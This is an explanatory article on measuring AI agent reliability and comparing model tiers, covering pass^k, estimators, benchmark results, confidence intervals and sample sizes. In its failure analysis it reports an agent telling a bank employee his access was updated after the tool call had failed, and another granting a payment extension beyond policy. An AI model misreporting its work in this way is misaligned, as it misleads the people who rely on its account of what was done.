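The table compares two imaginary models that both succeed in 60% of single attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, where it equals pass@1 raised to the power k, and highest when the model solves some tasks every time and the rest never, where it equals pass@1. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so a tester can't work out pass^k from pass@1 and has to repeat the tasks.

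A pass^8 of 1.7% refers to eight attempts at the same request, not to eight different requests from eight guests. Both models have the same pass@1, so each should get about five of those eight different requests right on average. But the hotel can learn which requests to send to staff only with the second model.

Repeated runs also make pass@1 more trustworthy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models on a question-answering test and found that the models' order changed in 29.3% of evaluations that used a single run per question. Two of the models were only 1.5 points apart, so some reordering was to be expected.

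### A tempting shortcut

A simpler way to estimate pass^k, called the plug-in estimator, is to raise a task's success rate to the power k, as (c ÷ n)ᵏ. For 19 successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass^20 of 36%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, because the only possible group of 20 runs includes the failure.

The unbiased estimator gives zero for a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which looks harsh, but the plug-in estimate is too high on average. If a model's true chance of success on a task is 95%, its true pass^20 is 36%. Over many sets of 20 runs, the unbiased estimator would give 100% a little over a third of the time and 0% otherwise, which averages 36%. The plug-in estimate would average about 52%.

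The difference matters much less when n is well above k. For nine successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 70% by the unbiased formula and 73% by the shortcut. A tester who has only ten runs per task should probably report pass^3 or pass^5 instead of pass^10. A report should also name the estimator, since the two can differ by many percentage points on the same runs.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

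*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of this kind. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks for agents that serve a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The average number of actions in a correct solution ranges from 4.4 in the shop to 8.8 in hotel booking, so the tasks are about as long as the seven-step booking change.

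Each of 18 models tried every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, played the customer and was supposed to give certain facts only when the agent asked. After each run, a program compared the final database with the correct one and failed the run if a required change was missing or wrong, or if there was an extra change. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message also had to meet a requirement, such as not disclosing confidential information.

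These are the results for eight of the models. The last three columns show how many tasks each model solved in all, some or none of its 20 runs.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, as published | All | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
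| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. GPT-5.6 Sol leads it by almost four points on pass@1, which could be due to chance, but trails it by 25 points on pass^20. Sol's results varied more between runs, as the last three columns show. Astra gave the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, always succeeding on 231 and always failing on 147. Sol's results varied on 358 tasks, and it succeeded in about 65% of its runs on those. A manager who tried each of those 358 tasks once with Sol would see mostly successes, but many of the same tasks would fail later.

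The same pattern is stronger for Kimi K3. It ranks first on pass@20, having solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, but it solved only 68 every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship at the time, so comparing its results with Astra's shows a change between generations. The comparison doesn't show what a customer gains by paying for a current pro model instead of the flash model of the same generation.

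The published pass^20 figures need a small correction. Li and colleagues say they used the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes and so hardly separates the weaker models. But their figure for Opus 5 is exactly 241 ÷ 507, which is the unbiased estimate. Using the unbiased estimator for every model leaves Opus 5 at 47.5% but lowers Astra to 45.6%, Sol to 16.2% and Qwen3.8-27B to 7.5%. The main result stands, though Astra is 1.9 points behind Opus 5 instead of less than one.

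The researchers counted errors in the connection to a model as failed runs, so some failures may not reflect the model's performance. Pass^20 is very sensitive to these errors. If a model solved a task perfectly but 1% of its runs ended in a connection error, its pass^20 on that task would be only 82%. Models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at medium, with at most 4,096 tokens per reply, so other settings could change the ranking.

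The overall ranking is a poor guide for the hotel. On the 104 hotel-booking tasks, Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 50%, against 68% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Short tasks would also have shown little of the difference between models. When Li and colleagues gave eight of the models a standard set of 164 short programming exercises, the scores fell within five points, while the same models' scores on Thinkingbox were spread over 47 points.

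Reliability also changes the cost comparison. At September 2026 prices, a successful run cost about $0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.29 with Astra and $0.48 with Opus 5. The researchers also divided the cost of each model's whole test by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 runs, which gave $7.45 for Astra, $9.76 for Sol and $13.30 for Opus 5. The second measure matters more to an employer who plans to hand over only the tasks that a model always gets right, but the amounts depend on the choice of 20 runs and don't predict the price of future work.

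### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four types. The shares are averages over the models.

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error, a refused action or a failed search | 79.9% |
| The agent changed a record, but the result was wrong | 10.3% |
| The agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply, or without a required confirmation | 7.0% |
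| The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9% |

A program assigned the failure types in a fixed order, starting with tool problems. A run with both an unrepaired tool error and a wrong record therefore counts only as a tool problem, so the table can't show that tool problems caused four fifths of the failures.

One failed run began when a bank employee who could already read records in an internal system asked for permission to edit them. The agent tried to grant the new permission, but the call failed because he already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission first. Instead, it told him that it had updated his access, then ended the conversation.

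In another run, a customer asked an insurer for more time to pay. The agent looked up her history and found two earlier extensions, the most the policy allowed in a year. It granted a third, and every tool call worked. Like the missing €40 fee, this mistake left no sign of a problem in the conversation or the tool results.

Such failures are easy to miss. In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs, 85% ended with a reply that seemed finished and asked no question. In 81%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records. In 67%, both were true and the last tool result contained no error, so a tester who took these three signs as success would pass most of the failures.

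In 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent passed the database check if it made the right changes, even if it then described them wrongly to the customer. The simulated customers were always cooperative and never changed their minds, so scores might be lower with real customers.

### Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.6

In the only pair of Claude tiers from the same generation, the cheaper model scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass@1 of 59.2%, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet also did better on pass^20, and a successful run cost about a third as much as with Opus.

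There are good reasons to doubt that Opus 4.6 is so much worse than Sonnet. It scored 69% in the shop, close to Sonnet's 72%, but only 8% in car insurance, where Sonnet scored 54%. On the short programming exercises, it scored slightly higher than Sonnet. It also wrote exactly the same program in all five attempts on 122 of the 164 exercises, while no OpenAI model did so on more than 16. Li and colleagues warn that they had not verified the Claude models' settings in the programming test, and they single out Opus 4.6 for its repetitive output.

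A faulty setting could also have affected the business tasks, though nothing in the results proves it. A buyer shouldn't conclude from this pair that a flash model beats a pro model on multi-step work. When a larger model loses by 27 points, testers should check its settings and read some of its failed runs before publishing the gap.

### What pass^k leaves out

A pass^k score doesn't show whether the agent can handle a reworded request, whether it can detect its own failures, or how much damage a failure does. It also doesn't separate ability from consistency, because a low score can come from a model that fails every time or from one that succeeds nine times in ten.

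Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure these things separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The paper is the full study behind the summary that found only modest gains in reliability over eighteen months, and it now covers 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers draw on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

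| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools break down, relative to normal success |
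| | Environment | Success when field names or date formats change, relative to normal success |
| | Prompt | Success with reworded instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close the stated confidence is to the actual result, task by task |
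| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they occur |

For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that gets a booking change right on eight of ten runs scores 0.36, while one that gets it wrong on all ten runs scores 1. The consistency score therefore means little without the success rate.

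The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The general-assistant tasks came from GAIA, which involves searching the web and working with files, and the customer-service tasks came from τ-bench. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They turned the models' randomness setting down to zero where possible, so ordinary settings might produce more variation than the study found.

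Outcome consistency was still low for all the models, including the newest. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often put them in a different order. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A hotel should therefore include several wordings of each request in its test.

On predictability, newer models, especially Claude models, have become better at judging how often they succeed overall. But on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. With most of these models, a rule such as "check any booking for which the agent is less than 80% confident" would miss many errors.

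The most recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the airline tasks was still a wrong charge or refund, the same kind of error as the missing fee. Another language model judged the violations, so the counts include its mistakes.

Larger models in the study were often no more consistent than smaller ones, although they were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. The study used only two sets of tasks and one harness per set, which is too little to establish how tiers differ in general.

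### Repeating the same tool calls

A tester can also check whether an agent does a task the same way each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Each model ran each task ten times, which produced 1,140 records of tool calls. The tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs came from the models.

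Yagubyan compared every pair of runs using two scores. The first is based on how many changes it would take to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, and it averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. The second measures how closely details in the calls, such as names, dates and search terms, agree, and it averaged 0.69. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently.

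Runs were correct 90% of the time where the sequence of tools was most stable, compared with 61% where it was less stable. Variation in the details had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to the hotel. Many of the details in the study could vary safely, such as the wording of a message or a search term, but in a booking change, the details of a tool call include the amount charged. If two runs call the same seven tools in the same order but one charges €60 and the other €100, one of them is wrong.

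When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests comparing the first two tool calls with a reference run to catch most inconsistent behaviour with little effort. But the agents needed only about two or three calls per task, so most differences had to appear early. The finding is weak evidence about jobs with 17 or 42 actions, where an agent has many later chances to go wrong.

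Agreement in the details fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on ambiguous ones, such as "What should I focus on this week?" Here too, the smaller models were no less consistent than the larger ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 on tool sequence and 0.81 on details, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.91 and 0.69, though with 19 tasks those differences could be due to chance.

### Harmless variation and consistent failure

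Whether variation matters depends on the result and on the rules for reaching it. If an agent sometimes looks up the room before the booking type and sometimes after, but always ends with the right dates and charge, the variation is harmless, though it may make the work harder to audit or its cost harder to predict. But an agent that sometimes changes the booking before the guest agrees has broken a rule, even if the final record is correct. For writing or brainstorming, the user may want variation.

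Perfect consistency can be just as misleading, because an agent may leave out the €40 fee on every run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, includes an expense-claim task on which the model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in each of three runs. The models Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on that task, but Qwen did not repeat it.

A consistent failure is often easier to deal with than an occasional one. The hotel could add a line about the late-change fee to the instructions and run the task again. The tester should first check that the task itself is sound, because a wrong answer key also produces a failure on every run. Almost half of the original τ-bench airline tasks contained errors.

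A model that succeeds 20 times in a row can still fail on the next attempt, so more attempts would probably produce failures on some of the tasks that Astra or Opus 5 solved every time.

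## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Once each tier has a score in each stratum, a tester can subtract one tier's score from the other's to find the gap and see whether it is larger on complex tasks. Estimating how much the gap might have differed with another, equally good set of tasks takes more effort.

The figures in this example are invented. A hotel chain tests a flash model and a pro model on 50 simple tasks and 50 complex ones. Each model attempts every task eight times, giving 400 runs per model in each stratum.

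| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flash model, successful runs | 384 of 400 (96%) | 208 of 400 (52%) |
| Pro model, successful runs | 392 of 400 (98%) | 296 of 400 (74%) |
| Tier gap | 2 points | 22 points |

From simple to complex tasks, the gap widens by 22 − 2 = 20 points.

### The overall gap depends on the mix

Averaged over all 100 tasks, the flash model scores 74% and the pro model 86%, a gap of 12 points. This gap depends on the tester's choice to write equal numbers of simple and complex tasks. If the hotel receives nine simple requests for each complex one, the overall gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 points. In general, the gap is 2 + 20w points, where w is the share of complex tasks, so it ranges from 2 points when all tasks are simple to 22 when all are complex. A report that gives the gap for each type of task lets readers calculate the overall gap for their own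 mix.

Work logs can make the better model look worse, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose staff send the flash model nine simple requests for each complex one, but send the pro model equal numbers of both. The flash model will then succeed on 91.6% of its logged requests and the pro model on 86%, although the pro model is better at both kinds of request.

The mix of tasks also affects published rankings. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 lost clearly to GPT-5.4 on hotel booking but narrowly beat it overall, because booking made up only about a fifth of the tasks and Opus 5 led by six points on the rest. If booking had made up more than about a quarter, GPT-5.4 would have come first.

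### Percentage points and log-odds

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. A 96% success rate means odds of 24 to 1, and 98% means 49 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The gap hardly widens on this scale, and it shrinks when measured as the share of failures avoided.

| Scale | Simple | Complex | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 22 | Widens by 20 |
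| Log-odds | 3.89 − 3.18 = 0.71 | 1.05 − 0.08 = 0.97 | Widens by 0.25 |
| Share of the flash model's failures that the pro model avoids | 50% | 46% | Narrows by 4 points |

The scales disagree mainly because scores cannot exceed 100%. The flash model scores 96% on the simple tasks, so no model could beat it by more than four points there. On those tasks, the pro model's odds of success are about twice the flash model's. If they were also twice as high on complex tasks, the pro model would score about 69% there, and the gap would be 17 points. So the gap would widen by about 15 of the 20 points even if the pro model's advantage in odds stayed the same.

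Percentage points are the right scale for a purchase. The pro model gets 22 more of every hundred complex jobs right, and the hotel can multiply that by the cost of a failed job. Log-odds are better for a claim about the models themselves, such as "the pro model is especially good at long tasks", because they account for how close the scores are to 0% or 100%. The share of failures avoided is useful to a manager who already uses the flash model and wants to know how much repair work switching would eliminate.

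When success rates are near 100%, a few failures can change the log-odds gap substantially. The pro model failed eight of its 400 simple runs. With twelve failures, the log-odds gap on simple tasks would fall from 0.71 to 0.30. With four, it would rise to 1.42, making the log-odds gap smaller on complex tasks than on simple ones. Either change would move the percentage-point gap on simple tasks by only one point.

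A tester can estimate the widening in log-odds with a mixed logistic model, which allows for some tasks being harder than others. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one to test whether the effect of web search on accuracy depends on how people reach the model. The hotel's version would have a term for the tier, one for the stratum and one for their combination. The combination term estimates the widening for a typical task, and this estimate may differ somewhat from the 0.25 calculated from averages.

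### Counting tasks instead of runs

The hotel has 1,600 runs but only 100 tasks, and the uncertainty depends more on the number of tasks. If the flash model can't handle a booking paid for with two cards, it may fail that task eight times, but those failures show only one weakness.

In a trial for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.48. With eight runs per task, a standard formula gives a variance for a model's score that is 1 + 7 × 0.48, or about 4.4, times what it would be if the runs were independent. At that correlation, the hotel's 400 runs would give an estimate only as precise as about 92 independent runs would.

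Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 104 hotel-booking tasks, 20 times each, for a total of 2,080 runs. The standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) was still 4.4 points, but would have been 1.1 if the runs had been independent. Understated standard errors seem to be common, whatever the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

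Whether to count the choice of tasks as a source of error depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the tasks in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar tasks. Two models can differ clearly on the test tasks without differing clearly on the wider range. The hotel wants to know how the models will handle requests from next month's guests, so it needs the wider measure and must treat its 100 tasks as a sample. No formula can correct for test tasks that don't resemble the real requests.

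If the 50 complex tasks are ten requests in five wordings each, the tester should also treat each request as one unit. Otherwise, the standard error can be too small. Miller (2024) reports in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

### Pairing the tiers by task

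Both tiers attempt the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. If the flash model succeeds in three of eight runs on a task and the pro model in seven, the difference for that task is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. The tier gap is the average of these differences. Miller gives its standard error as

SE = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. If the tester repeated the whole test many times with new tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

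Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 on simple tasks, where both models nearly always succeed, and 0.35 on complex ones. The standard errors are then 1.4 and 4.9 percentage points. The two strata contain different tasks, so their variances add:

SE of the widening = √(0.10² ÷ 50 + 0.35² ÷ 50) = 0.051

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the gap widens by 20 points from simple to complex tasks, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 30. The interval for the gap on complex tasks is 12 to 32 points. On simple tasks it is −0.8 to 4.8, so the test doesn't establish that the pro model is better on them. Wrongly treating the 400 complex runs as independent would reduce the margin on the complex gap from 9.7 points to 6.5.

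Pairing helps because the two models tend to do worse on the same tasks, and subtracting their scores task by task removs that shared difficulty. If the correlation between their scores on the complex tasks is 0.38, ignoring the pairing raises the margin from 9.7 to about 12 points. The hotel would then need about 80 complex tasks instead of 50 to bring the margin back to 9.7. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example with 164 short programming exercises. With one run per exercise, two typical models have to differ by about 12 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, but by only eight for a paired test.

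Providers often sell more than two tiers, and four tiers make six pairs. Comparing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one gap will look real by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's method to three or more models and recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### Bootstrapping over tasks

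The bootstrap is another way to get the interval. It imitates drawing new sets of tasks by drawing repeatedly from the tasks at hand:

1. For each task, average the eight runs of each tier and subtract, which gives 100 differences.
2. Draw 50 simple tasks at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the complex tasks.
3. Average the differences in each stratum and subtract the simple average from the complex one.
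4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and sort the results. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

Resampling tasks within each stratum keeps the mix of tasks fixed, as *AgentHPOBench* (2026) does with its task categories. Each resampled task includes the results of both tiers, which keeps them paired. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses the same procedure, with 20,000 draws, for a difference between two differences like the widening here. A purchase shouldn't depend on whether an interval just includes or just excludes zero, because another method may give a different answer. For one effect in that paper, the bootstrap interval just excluded zero, while a second method gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

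Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Wang shows that it gives nearly the same answer as the formula. The more serious disagreement is about small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that both methods make intervals too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap below 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics below 15. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15.

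The hotel has 50 tasks per stratum, so the warning applies. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that a model answers once, either right or wrong. Averages over eight runs can also fall in between, so the problem is probably milder on the complex tasks. It may not be milder on the simple tasks, where most differences are exactly zero. This hardly affects the finding that the gap widens, because the interval would exclude zero even with a margin of 15 points instead of 10.

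The tester could also use the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, whose 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time even in small tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also sees a need for better methods than simple tests on averages, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, which forces testers to work with small samples.

Both the formula and the bootstrap are unreliable when a model never fails. If both tiers succeeded in every simple run, every resampled gap would be zero, so the interval would run from zero to zero. But the exact method that *DMAIC-Bench* uses for such cases shows that a perfect score on 50 tasks is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 94%.

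In log-odds, the same invented data show the gap widening by 0.25, with an interval from roughly −0.8 to 1.3. The hotel has good evidence that the pro model prevents more failures per hundred jobs on complex work than on simpler work, but almost no evidence about whether the pro model's advantage in odds is also larger.

### How many tasks the test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Adapted to the widening, Miller's formula for the number of tasks per stratum is

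n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ δ²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two strata and δ is the smallest widening worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a widening of five points,

n = 7.84 × (0.10² + 0.35²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 415

That is 830 tasks, or more than 13,000 runs if each of the two tiers runs every task eight times. Detecting a widening of ten points takes about 104 tasks per stratum, because doubling δ divides n by four. With 50 per stratum, the hotel has an 80% chance of detecting a widening of about 14 points. If that test shows no significant widening, the gap could still have widened enough to matter.

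An unequal split is more efficient because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the complex tasks. About 140 simple tasks and 495 complex ones would give the same power as 415 of each, with almost 200 fewer tasks in total. The saving in money is smaller, since complex tasks cost more to write and run.

The two standard deviations have to come from a trial or an earlier test, so the answer is only a rough guide. It also depends heavily on the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) measured how much of a public test is needed to reach the same decision as the full test. Deciding which agent was ahead took 15% of the tasks in one test and 90% in another. In a third, SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of comparisons unresolved. When the decision depended on a ten-point difference, 35% of SWE-bench Lite was enough.

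Official guidance helps less with this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost, but does not cover testing agents or interpreting results. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates how many tasks are needed to compare two models.

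### More runs or more tasks

The variance of the paired differences has two parts:

s² = ω² + (σ²flash + σ²pro) ÷ K

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between the tiers from task to task, the two σ² terms are the variances between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Increasing K reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the σ² terms.

Suppose that on complex tasks ω² is 0.0875 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.28. With eight runs, s² is 0.1225, which gives the standard deviation of 0.35 used above. The table shows what the hotel would get from dividing 400 complex runs per tier in different ways.

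| Complex tasks | Runs per task | Margin on the complex gap, in points | Largest k for pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | ±5.9 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | ±6.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | ±7.8 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | ±9.7 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | ±14.0 | 20 |

For the same number of runs, more tasks always give a narrower interval. With 50 tasks, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of about eight points. In Miller's 198-question example, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

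The first few runs are still valuable. Wang found that in paired comparisons, results typically vary more between runs than between questions. On the short programming exercises, averaging over many runs cut the smallest detectable difference from about eight points to between two and four. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers and from models with similar scores, so averaging may help less when comparing two tiers whose scores are far apart.

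*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also points out that every extra run uses money that could have covered another task. But a tester may spend an hour writing a complex task and checking its correct result, while running it again might cost a dollar. A hotel that can write only 50 good tasks should therefore run each one several times.

Calculating pass^k also requires at least k runs per task. Suppose the flash model solves eight of the 50 complex tasks in all eight runs and the pro model solves 17. Their pass^8 scores are 16% and 34%. The gap is 18 points, with an interval of about 5 to 31 points. This interval still depends on the number of tasks. The tester can bootstrap it in the same way by calculating pass^8 for each task before resampling the tasks, as *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) does with pass^4.

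### Errors outside the interval

Resampling tasks can't reveal an error that affects every task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, varying the agent's computing resources changed scores on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six points. If one tier ran on a slower machine, the interval would not account for the effect on that tier's scores.

A simple check is to run the same tier twice, a few days apart, and calculate the gap between the two runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) did this with an unchanged customer-service agent. The difference was zero, but its interval ran from about −7 to +7 points, so the paper treats differences of a few points on those tasks as noise. If the hotel's two runs differ by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed, and the tester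 should find it before comparing tiers.

### A template for the results

Few published tests include enough information to judge a gap. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 papers on AI tests, of which only 16% reported any statistics. The table below follows Miller's suggested format, with standard errors in brackets, and adds the widening, the log-odds and pass^8. Its entries are the invented results from the hotel example.

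| | Simple | Complex | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks × runs per tier | 50 × 8 | 50 × 8 | |
| Flash model, pass@1 | 96% (1.4) | 52% (4.9) | |
| Pro model, pass@1 | 98% (0.9) | 74% (3.9) | |
| Correlation between tiers, by task | 0.23 | 0.38 | |
| Tier gap, in points | 2 (1.4) | 22 (4.9) | 20 (5.1) |
| 95% interval | −0.8 to 4.8 | 12 to 32 | 10 to 30 |
| Gap in log-odds, 95% interval | 0.71 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.97 (0.5 to 1.4) | 0.25 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
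| Flash / pro model, pass^8 | 80% / 88% | 16% / 34% | |
| Gap in pass^8, 95% interval | 8 (−3 to 19) | 18 (5 to 31) | 10 (−7 to 27) |

Below the table, the tester adds these notes:

- **Source of the tasks:** where they came from, and how many are rewordings of the same request
- **Method:** paired differences by task, and whether the interval comes from the formula, the bootstrap or a Bayesian model
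- **Overall gap for a stated mix:** 4 points (1.3 to 6.7) with nine simple tasks to each complex one
- **Sensitivity:** an 80% chance of detecting a widening of 14 points
- **Repeat run:** the difference between two runs of the same model, with the dates
- **Comparisons made:** every pair of models and every measure the tester tried, including those that showed nothing

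## What published comparisons of tiers have found

Of the published comparisons covered here, McMillan's February 2026 database study is the closest to the test described above. It tested flash and pro models from three providers at all five of its complexity levels. The other studies mostly report a single average for each model, though some used newer models or repeated the tasks.

### Database queries at five levels

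The agents searched files that described a database of 24 tables, then wrote a query to answer a question. A query passed if its results overlapped at least 90% with the correct ones. Level 1 questions need one table, for example to count its rows. Level 2 questions combine two tables, level 3 three or four, and level 4 four or more with several layers of calculation. Level 5 questions need at least five tables and nested queries. The scores are success rates in percent, with the pro model first.

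| Pro / flash model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 93 / 93 | 94 / 87 | 94 / 71 | 64 / 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | 94 / 94 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 83 | 81 / 75 | 74 / 40 |
| GPT-5.2 / GPT-5 mini | 95 / 95 | 89 / 88 | 96 / 82 | 85 / 71 | 54 / 49 |
| Average gap, in points | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 25 |

Opus succeeds more than twice as often as Haiku at level 5, but a buyer who tested only the first two levels would see almost no reason to pay for Opus.

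Part of this widening comes from measuring in percentage points, but the Claude and Gemini gaps also widen in log-odds. The gap between Opus and Haiku is about 0.9 at level 3, 1.9 at level 4 and 1.5 at level 5. The gap between the two Gemini models rises from 0.35 at level 4 to 1.45 at level 5.

The OpenAI pair doesn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5 mini by 14 points at levels 3 and 4 but by only five at level 5. A floor effect can't explain the smaller gap, since both models still succeed about half the time at level 5.

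Chance is one possible reason. The main experiment has 8,401 runs, or about 100 for each combination of model, file format and way of supplying the files. That probably means about 20 questions per level, each run once per combination, so the 95% margin of error on a gap would be roughly 15 to 20 points. The 35-point Claude gap is too large to be chance, but the true OpenAI gap at level 5 could be zero or more than 20 points.

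The gap also depends on the harness. When McMillan put the whole description of the database into the prompt, so that the models didn't have to search for it, the overall gap between the OpenAI models grew from 6.7 points to 12.6, and the Gemini gap shrank from 8.1 to 3.4. Opus's lead over Haiku also varied with file format, from eight points with YAML, a common format, to 14 or 15 with the three others.

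Sometimes the weaker model took more steps to get the same result. In a separate experiment on finding the right tables, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tables. But Haiku once needed 16 searches in an unfamiliar file format for a request that took it three in YAML, while Opus never made more than four tool calls at that size. A tester who recorded only success rates would miss this difference.

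Newer models have since replaced all six. Current flash models may correctly answer level 5 questions that Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and the gap between tiers would then start at harder tasks. Each question also ends in a single query, so an early mistake can make the answer wrong but can't change a live system.

### Three OpenAI tiers, two attempts each

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, three tiers of one model generation. Each model made two attempts at each of 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. All three ran in OpenAI's Codex harness at medium reasoning effort.

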